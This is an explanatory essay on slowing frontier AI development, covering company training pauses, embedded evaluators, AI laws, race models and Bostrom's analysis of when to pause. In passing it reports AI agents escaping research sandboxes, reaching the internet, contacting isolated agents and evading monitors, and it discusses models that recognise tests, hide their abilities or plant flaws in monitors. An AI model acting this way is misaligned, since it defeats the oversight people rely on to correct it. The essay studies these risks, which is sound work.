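OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in the second half of 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, it paused part of its newest models' training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models.

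According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI used the second pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents succeeded. They found previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI relied on, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October.

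This complete safeguard cycle took 11 days and found real holes, in a setting where people could still correct the models' failures. But OpenAI's standard for success was modest. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out routes they could exploit with effort.

Outsiders have had to take some of these precautions on trust. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had restarted training three weeks earlier. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research had disclosed weaknesses they found in OpenAI's systems during a trial review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents prevent monitoring of hundreds of their actions. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every flaw that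 affected its working safeguards, but they hadn't checked the fixes.

By then several people in the industry were asking for a slower pace. In September, OpenAI called for developers to produce safety cases before continuing frontier training runs. Employees of AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei proposed that companies let in outside evaluators, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek an agreement with China on AI safety.

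The evaluators would be "embedded", meaning they would work inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else, and OpenAI promised to match it. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the evaluators have since begun work at Anthropic. Chan and colleagues compare such arrangements with nuclear regulation in the United States, where government inspectors are based at the power plants.

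Embedded evaluators could make it much harder for a company to hide or overlook what it is doing. But OpenAI's own staff saw the agents' message board in May and the attack still happened in July. An evaluator who notices something similar will need a way to make the company stop, which access alone doesn't provide.

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, went further. Anthropic moved the start of pre-training for its next frontier model from November to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company has also paused the general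 release of new advanced models.

The second essay is the clearest case so far of a developer slowing down in advance rather than in response to a failure. Six weeks is short compared with the years some safety research may need, but Amodei described it as substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would give up half of it.

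Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to do research on later ones. This resembles Chalmers's cautious intelligence explosion, in which people study each generation before they permit the next. The wait would add about 15% to a generation that takes three months, but it would double one that automation had shortened to two weeks. Because every generation must take at least 14 days, the company can't complete more than 26 in a year.

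Two weeks is still much shorter than the six-month safeguard cycle in the earlier illustration. In two weeks, a safety team could run its existing tests on the new model, but it would struggle to invent a test for a new kind of failure. The rule also applies only to Anthropic, which can change it.

Amodei considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He hopes instead for a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices attract recruits and its competitors then copy them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to run the Race to the Top, and so draws its competitors into both races. He agrees that good practices attract recruits, but he thinks even the best companies' practices are badly inadequate.

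Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. One day's trading is weak evidence, and shareholders may be less patient if a competitor overtakes Anthropic during the six-week delay.

### What the law requires

Laws are harder for a company to escape than voluntary rules, which it can withdraw when they become expensive. Lawmakers have drawn heavily on the companies' frameworks in writing these laws.

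California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework and follow it, to report serious safety incidents to the state, and to protect employees who raise concerns. Developers must also explain how they manage catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers, and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of these risks.

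California's law lets each developer choose its own thresholds and safeguards, and the state can penalise a developer for breaking its own published rules. Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with the law, so California can't necessarily enforce the promises in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than a millionth of Anthropic's recent stock market value of $1.3 trillion, as reported by Scripps News.

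The final version of New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. The governor signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. The length of the tasks that AI can complete has recently doubled every three months, and at that rate it would grow sixteenfold in the year before the Act takes effect.

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Those with the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and a code of practice describes how they can do so. The duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market, and the company must consider their risks both before and after launch. It is much less clear what the Act requires for a model that the company never intends to sell, which might include an AI system that only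 does research inside an American laboratory.

President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. These checks could cover internal systems, since an auditor who can see only public products wouldn't learn much. The accord has no legal force, so nobody can take a company to court for ignoring it.

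| Measure | Legal force | Does it reach systems used only internally? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Yes, through published rules and risk summaries for the state |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Largely as in California |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Binding since August 2025 | Before a market launch, but unclear if no launch is planned |
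| White House accord | Voluntary | Possibly, through auditors and internal controls |

The two state laws rely on disclosure and fines. Neither requires a company to get permission before it trains a model or uses one to do research. Mathur reports that Amodei wants legislation that would let regulators block internal training or deployment, as well as commercial releases, when the risk is unacceptable.

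Chan and colleagues suggest further measures that governments could prepare before an intelligence explosion and activate if one begins. Governments could limit how far capabilities may rise within a given period, or arrange with data centre operators to pause particular research workloads. Chan and colleagues also warn that a badly written law could let a government slow every company except one it favours.

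### Low marks for existential safety

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, tries to measure how well companies are preparing. For its AI Safety Index, it collects public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire, and a panel of independent experts grades each company in six areas. One area, existential safety, covers a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

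In the December 2025 edition, none of the eight companies scored above a D in this area. Anthropic and OpenAI did best overall, with a C+ each. The panel found that companies were aiming for superintelligence without a credible plan for controlling it.

These grades warrant caution. The institute has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, so it isn't neutral about the companies it assesses, though an outside panel assigns the grades. The experts can grade only what they can see, which favours a company that publishes a mediocre plan over one that keeps a better plan secret. A low grade also doesn't distinguish between a company that has neglected a precaution it knows how to take and one that lacks a solution because nobody has found one. The edition came out before Anthropic's new policy, the OpenAI pauses and the embedded evaluators, though none of these would obviously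 supply the missing plan.

### Why a careful team might still cut corners

Companies may know what they ought to do and still not do it. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a certain ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow it down:

*progress = ability − safety*

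The team with the most progress wins the race. The winning team's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster, so a safety level of 0.2 means an 80% chance of disaster.

Suppose that team A has an ability of 0.7 and team B has 0.5, that both know this, and that each thinks a victory for the other would be as bad as a disaster. B gains nothing by losing safely, so it will give up all its precautions if that could win the race. Its progress would then be 0.5. To stay ahead, A must lower its safety level to just under 0.2, which leaves about an 80% chance of disaster when it wins.

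If a third team with an ability of 0.65 joins, A can take precautions of only 0.05 without falling behind, and the chance of disaster rises to 95%. A third team with an ability of 0.4 would make no difference, because A already has to stay ahead of B. More teams are therefore dangerous mainly because they make it more likely that one of them is close behind the leader.

The chance of disaster also depends on how hostile the teams are to each other. If B thought a safe victory for A was worth half as much as its own, A could choose a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster would fall from 80% to 60%. B could overtake A only by choosing a safety level below 0.2, and it would value such an unsafe victory less than letting A win. The chance of disaster would also fall if winning depended more on ability and less on skipping precautions, because A could then take more precautions without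 being overtaken.

The model's most surprising result is that knowledge of the teams' abilities can make the race more dangerous. If two teams' abilities are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and neither team knows even its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5. A team that cut this to 0.49 would raise its chance of winning from 50% to about 51%, a relative gain of 2%, but its victory would also be 2% less likely to be safe, so it has no reason to change its safety level in either direction.

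If both teams' abilities are public, the leader can take only as much care over safety as its lead allows. The average gap in ability between two teams is a third, so the average chance of disaster is two thirds. The table shows the results for larger races, which also assume that each team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

| Number of teams | Chance of disaster if teams know no abilities | Average chance if they know all abilities |
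| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

These percentages aren't forecasts. The model assumes that there is a single winner, that each team chooses its safety level once, and that there are no laws or agreements. It also assumes that precautions only slow a team down. In reality, a company whose agents attack other companies may lose customers and weeks of training time, so some precautions help a company more than they slow it down. Amodei's Race to the Top depends on there being many such precautions.

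The result about knowledge concerns what teams know about one another's abilities, so the reporting rules in the previous section need not conflict with it. Companies could report details of their capabilities to a regulator in confidence and publish details of their safeguards. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors depends on knowing about their safeguards. If B could see that A was keeping its precautions, and trusted A to continue, B would have less reason to abandon its own.

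The model does support part of Anthropic's case for dropping its pledge, because a team that insists on full safety will lose to a close rival that doesn't. But by the same reasoning, a promise to be careful "when in the lead" offers little protection if the lead is only a few months. A law that required the same precautions of every team would slow them all without changing their order, so the leader could be careful and still win.

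## Is it better to prepare before the system exists or to pause once it does?

If a law did slow every developer equally, people would still have to decide when to use the extra time. They could use it before anyone can build a superintelligence, while researchers have only weaker systems to study. Or they could wait until the real system is ready and hold it back while they examine it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leans towards the later pause. He sums up the idea as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": developers move quickly until they can build AGI, then pause briefly before they deploy it fully. (He doesn't distinguish sharply between AGI and superintelligence here.)

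### The safety windfall

Bostrom divides the time before launch into two phases. In Phase 1 nobody can build the system yet, so safety researchers work on theory and on weaker models without knowing which algorithms will matter. Phase 2 begins when a system is ready and its developers hold it back. They can run it under restrictions, raise its abilities slowly to see what goes wrong, and use it to speed up their own research. He expects a burst of progress at this point, which he calls a "safety windfall". Progress slows as researchers use up the easy discoveries, so he splits Phase 2 into four subphases.

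| Stage | Length | Share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phase 1 | Up to 20 years | 5% or 10% |
| Phase 2a | 3.6 months | 70% |
| Phase 2b | 1 year | 25% |
| Phase 2c | 5 years | 5% or 10% |
| Phase 2d | No end | 2% |

At these rates, the first 16 months of a pause remove 48% of the risk. Researchers progressing at 5% a year in Phase 1 would need more than 12 years to remove as much.

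An example shows why Bostrom would build the system quickly and then pause before launching it. Suppose that AGI is five years away, that launching it today would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that safety research done before the system exists removes 5% of the risk each year. According to the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best pause is then about nine months, and the system would launch 5.8 years from now with a risk of about 9.4%. If developers could skip the five years, the best plan would be to build the system at once and pause for 1.3 years. The risk at launch would be about 10.5%, but the benefits would arrive four and a half years sooner.

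The rates are assumptions that nobody has measured. Some evidence suggests that people learn things from real systems that they don't learn from theory and earlier models. Anthropic learned how reckless Mythos 5 could be only by running it. But it learned this because the model had broken into a real company, and discovering a superintelligence's flaws that way would be dangerous.

Bostrom puts all the danger from the AI at the moment of launch. He acknowledges that there may be no single moment, but he thinks the same considerations would apply to a gradual deployment. His model allows the world to become more dangerous during the pause, for example because other AI systems help people make weapons, but it leaves out the chance that the paused system escapes while researchers are studying it. Suppose this chance is 2% a month and an escape would be catastrophic. Phase 2a lowers the launch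 risk from 20% to about 14%, but the chance of an escape during those 3.6 months is 7%. The total risk is still 20%, so developers gain nothing from the windfall. They benefit only if they have already built an enclosure that holds, which they would have to do in Phase 1.

### Counting only the people now alive

A 10% chance of killing everyone would be an extraordinary risk to accept, but Bostrom compares taking it to performing a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

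His simplest calculation compares two life expectancies. People alive today can expect about 40 more years on average. If medicine kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching a superintelligence immediately would therefore raise life expectancy as long as

*(1 − risk of catastrophe) × 1,400 > 40*

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If the superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

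When people can wait, they have to weigh the lives lost during the delay against the risk that safety work removes. In Bostrom's model, a life expectancy of 40 years means 2.5% of people die each year. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Another year of safety work removes two percentage points of risk. But 2.5% of people will die during that year, and four fifths of them would have survived an immediate launch, so the delay also lowers the average chance of survival by two points. The best wait in this case is only about eight months.

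The model probably exaggerates the harm of a short delay. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.8% of the world's eight billion people die each year, a third of Bostrom's figure. He gives everyone the same chance of dying each year, but most people are young and will die decades from now. With the lower figure, a year's delay takes about 0.6 percentage points off people's chance of survival and adds two, so they should clearly wait longer. The death rate can also matter a great deal in his fuller model. In one scenario with a 50% initial risk, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 if medicine almost eliminates ageing before the launch.

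Even so, the policy allows very high risks. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, a system is ready today and launching it would carry a 99% risk of catastrophe. The best pause is 6.3 years, after which the risk would still be 40% at his assumed rates. Further safety work would then lower the risk so slowly that, he calculates, people now alive would lose more by waiting than by launching.

These results depend on whose interests count. Bostrom considers only people who exist now and leaves future generations for later work, although he argued in 2003 that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made human extinction less likely. Suppose that the risk at launch is 10% and falls by 2% of its current value each year, and that the chance of extinction from other causes is 0.1% a year. Someone who cares only about whether humanity survives gains 0.2 percentage points from a safer launch by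 waiting a year and loses 0.09 to other causes, so they should wait for more than 35 years. Under Bostrom's assumptions about mortality, people now alive lose more than two points by waiting that same year.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's restriction to one ethical view works as a "deniability clause". If readers find the advice reckless, Bostrom can reply that he was only working out what that view implies. Häggström thinks Bostrom is still responsible for which view he chose to publish on first, since a superintelligence might arrive before the later work does.

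Häggström also complains that Bostrom measures people's well-being and mostly ignores what they want. Many people care about future generations, and Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone took such a risk, and he points out that Bostrom doesn't mention consent.

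In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend this ethical view as correct or as his own overall view. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible position, and so worth examining separately. He also argued that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people who might live in the distant future. A commenter answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to human extinction, and that by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim hope of immortality.

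Häggström's objection is strong against using the calculation to guide policy, and Bostrom says the calculation doesn't support any particular policy. The objection is much weaker against the idea of a windfall. If researchers learn fastest from the finished system, a pause at that stage is valuable no matter whose interests count, though people who care about future generations would want a longer one and have less reason to hurry beforehand.

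### What a passed test is worth

Bostrom also considers what developers should do when they don't know how dangerous the system is. He supposes that the chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99%, which averages 50%. Developers then test the system, and its chance of failing the test equals its risk, so a system with a 5% risk passes 95% of the time.

When a system passes a test, developers can update the probability of each level by multiplying it by the chance of a pass at that level, then scaling the results to add up to 100%. The table assumes that the system doesn't change between tests.

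| Risk of catastrophe | Probability before testing | After one pass | After two passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 14.3% | 28.3% | 34.8% |
| 5% | 14.3% | 27.1% | 32.1% |
| 20% | 14.3% | 22.9% | 22.7% |
| 50% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 8.9% |
| 80% | 14.3% | 5.7% | 1.4% |
| 95% | 14.3% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 14.3% | 0.3% | Less than 0.1% |
| **Average risk** | **50%** | **20%** | **12%** |

Two passes almost rule out the worst systems but do little to distinguish moderately dangerous systems from fairly safe ones. If developers initially considered risks of 10% and 20% equally likely, they would need about 20 passes in a row before the 10% risk became ten times as likely as the 20% risk.

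Developers couldn't run 20 tests quickly. In the full model, they can run a new one only when safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, because Bostrom assumes people learn to test a system as they learn to make it safer. At his rates, the first test comes about two months into the pause and the second about seven months in. Passing both would bring the average risk to about 13%. This is no better than the 12% in the table, even though the system has become safer, because a safer system passes more easily, which makes each pass weaker evidence.

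Developers who can test the system don't have to fix a launch date in advance. They can launch early if it keeps passing and continue working on it if it fails. In one scenario in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, this approach lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about five and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%, but people still gain overall because they get the benefits sooner.

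All of this assumes that a dangerous system often fails its tests. If the system recognises every test and behaves well, it always passes, however dangerous it is. Each probability in the table is then multiplied by 100%, which leaves it unchanged, so the average risk stays at 50% however many tests the system passes.

Concealment is still a serious problem when only some systems do it. Suppose that half of the systems at each risk level always pass, and the other half behave as Bostrom assumes. One pass lowers the average risk to 40%, and a second lowers it to 39%. After ten passes it is back up to 41%, because a perfect record suggests that the system belongs to the half that always passes. A failure is much more informative, since only systems in the other half can fail. A single failure raises the average risk to 80%, the same as it would if no systems concealed their risk.

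Developers would therefore learn more from their pause if they could make concealment harder, for example by examining a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. They can develop such methods on today's models, which already recognise many tests as tests.

### The case for stopping first

Yudkowsky and Soares oppose building the system quickly and studying it afterwards. As Bostrom summarises their 2025 book, they want nations to enforce a global treaty banning advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms. The treaty would have no end date, though they seem to favour building a superintelligence eventually. They suggest that people genetically engineered for exceptional intelligence could help the world through that transition.

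They think a superintelligence built with anything like today's knowledge would almost certainly kill everyone. If the system can escape or deceive the people studying it, the first attempt that has to succeed comes on the first day of Phase 2, the pause after the system is built. Developers would then gain no extra safety progress from having the system to study, and they would have to do all the necessary research before building it.

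Bostrom's simpler timing model, which has no windfall, leads to similar advice if one accepts Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism. With an initial risk of 99% and safety progress of 1% a year, the best wait is about 35 years. It grows to 97 years if people care 3% less about each successive year of the future, and with no safety progress they should never launch. The two sides therefore disagree about facts as well as ethics. An important factual question is whether people could safely study a finished superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think anyone could, so they would give up the windfall.

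But a ban would also limit what researchers could learn. They would have only weaker systems to study, as Belrose objected in 2023, and might spend decades on methods that don't work on a superintelligence. A ban on better algorithms would also cut off some safety research, because the same experiment can make a model both easier to control and more capable. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that this is why they put their hopes in more intelligent people. That plan requires the treaty to last for at least a generation.

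Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Research could move to secret programmes or to less cooperative countries, and an exemption for national security could move it into the military. Governments might build a powerful apparatus to enforce the pause and keep it for other purposes.

A pause could also make the eventual takeoff faster. If companies stopped training new models but chips and algorithms kept improving, developers could use all of those improvements at once when the pause ended. The ban that Yudkowsky and Soares propose covers both chips and algorithms, so it would avoid this problem if governments could enforce it. But algorithm research is much harder to inspect than a data centre, because a few people with a whiteboard can do some of it.

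### Letting early AI systems do the safety work

A plan between these positions, which Joe Carlsmith discussed in 2025, is to have early automated researchers do much of the safety work. Bostrom includes such help in his windfall, but it could start earlier, with systems that are good at research and still too weak to defeat their overseers. It would produce far more safety research in a given period than people could do themselves. Automated researchers have already outperformed human ones on some alignment problems that a program can score.

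The obvious objection is that people would have to trust the AI researcher's work. A misaligned researcher could pass its own aims on to its successor, or design a monitor with a weakness only it knew. As with Good's docile machine, developers would need to align the researcher before it could help them with alignment, which looks circular.

Using an AI researcher to help make a superintelligence safe isn't entirely circular, because the first researcher is much weaker than a superintelligence. People can check more of its work, limit what it can access, and try again if it fails. They can also start with work that is easy to check, such as finding inputs that make a monitor fail. They would need to trust the researcher much more if it proposed a theory of why its successor would be safe.

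Errors could also build up if each generation of AI aligned the next. If each handover had a 95% chance of preserving the intended aims, and people never caught a mistake, the aims would survive five handovers 77% of the time and ten handovers 60% of the time. People can improve these odds by stopping to check between generations, which takes time.

Speed affects this plan because the AI is useful enough to help and too weak to do irreversible harm for only a limited period. Suppose it becomes dangerous at four times the ability at which it becomes useful, or two doublings later. The period then lasts two years if ability doubles every year, but only three months if it doubles every six weeks. A company could make up for some of the lost time by assigning more of its automated researchers to safety. If it raised their share from 5% to 50%, and the work grew in proportion, it would do as much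 in three months as it would have done in 30 at the earlier rate. Companies would find it easier to commit to this before an explosion than during a race.

### Preparations that a superintelligence can't make for people

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people should prepare for more than alignment, because some problems arise too early to leave to an aligned superintelligence, and the opportunity to solve others closes before it arrives. They agree that some work should wait. For example, spending more on a manual search for new drugs makes little sense if AI will soon do it far better.

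One early problem is that a small group of people could use moderately advanced AI to take control of a country or a company. A later superintelligence would not help remove them, because they would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come before the danger of an AI takeover, because it is easier for an AI to help people who already have money and authority than to take power itself, starting from nothing.

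Some agreements are possible only before people know who will build superintelligence first. The United States and China could agree now that whichever country does so will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. A country should prefer a guaranteed 20% of an enormous gain to a 20% chance of all of it, but once it has the superintelligence, it no longer has this reason to share. Likewise, within a country, almost everyone might support limits on personal power until some of them see a chance to exceed those limits. The winner would still need a reason to keep its promise, though, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that such commitments are very hard to make credible.

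Other preparations take years. Countries negotiate treaties slowly, officials need time to learn the subject, and political leaders serve terms of several years, so the wrong person may be in office when an explosion happens. Researchers could influence companies by refusing to work for those that cross certain lines, but they will lose most of that influence once AI can do their jobs.

People can also change how much a superintelligence helps them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest deciding in advance what an AI should do in a rare but serious conflict, such as when a president orders it to do something that may violate the constitution. Governments could change the rules that keep officials from using the best models for sensitive work, so that officials don't face an intelligence explosion with worse advice than the public has. These preparations would be useful under any of the plans above.

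### Could anyone hold a pause during a fast takeoff?

Bostrom's argument requires a stage at which the system is ready, the danger hasn't begun, and someone can stop. In one sense such a stage is always available, because a model's weights don't change once training stops. Its developers could save the weights, switch off the machines and think for as long as they liked.

But researchers can't benefit from having the model unless they run it, which creates a risk of escape, and they will probably want to use it to speed up their work. If it redesigns the software around it or finds a better training method, the takeoff could continue during the pause. To prevent this, a company that lets the system do safety research would have to forbid it to use what it learns to make itself more capable.

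Developers also have to know when they've reached the right stage to pause. Amodei has said that everyone in Washington would know if a data centre contained the equivalent of a country of geniuses. Häggström answers that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its abilities. Even without deception, a fast takeoff could leave too little time to respond. In the earlier illustration, the fourth generation of AI lasts six weeks. A company that took two weeks to recognise a dangerous system and a month to agree on a pause would reach its decision just as the next generation arrived.

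The leading company could pause alone. Bostrom finds this relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thinks any company's current lead is only a few months. At his rates, a three-month pause removes 26% of the risk, compared with 48% for the full 16 months. A single company could therefore get more than half of the 16-month reduction if it were willing to give up its whole lead, but it couldn't sustain the longer pauses he recommends for the most dangerous systems.

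A government could make every company within its borders stop, which would end the race among them but not the race with foreign developers. Officials might also keep the pause for too long because, as Bostrom observes, whoever decides on the launch date may always prefer to put it off a little longer. If the pause required a new law, a takeoff lasting months could be over before the law came into force.

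For two countries with equally advanced AI, he suggests a short joint suspension of large training runs, with inspectors confirming that the biggest data centres are idle. This is fairly easy to check, but idle machines can't run safety experiments, so the pause would give up much of the windfall. If the countries allowed safety research to continue, inspectors would have to distinguish it from work on a stronger model, perhaps by limiting how much computing power each side could use.

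A fast takeoff makes stopping first look better in one respect, because a ban already in force doesn't require anyone to recognise the critical stage or act within weeks. But a fast takeoff also makes the ban easier to defeat, since a single secret project could go from an ordinary model to a superintelligence before inspectors found it. In a slow takeoff, inspectors might have years to notice the project's chips and electricity use.

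MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest responding to the speed of an intelligence explosion by starting it earlier, so that it lasts longer. If developers find the easy improvements to algorithms now, fewer will remain when AI takes over the research, and a shortage of chips will slow progress sooner. This resembles Bostrom's advice to hurry through Phase 1, though the reason is different. It could also go badly wrong, because people would certainly lose some preparation time and the slower takeoff might not happen.

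They also propose agreeing in advance on a trigger point that would mark the start of an explosion, such as AI doing half of the work of machine learning researchers. Companies could have training pause automatically at that point, and anyone who wanted to continue would have to make the case for restarting. Then, even if a generation lasted only six weeks, a delay in reaching agreement would prolong the pause instead of using up the time for it. This would work only if companies and governments had settled the measure, who would check it and who could approve a restart before the takeoff began.
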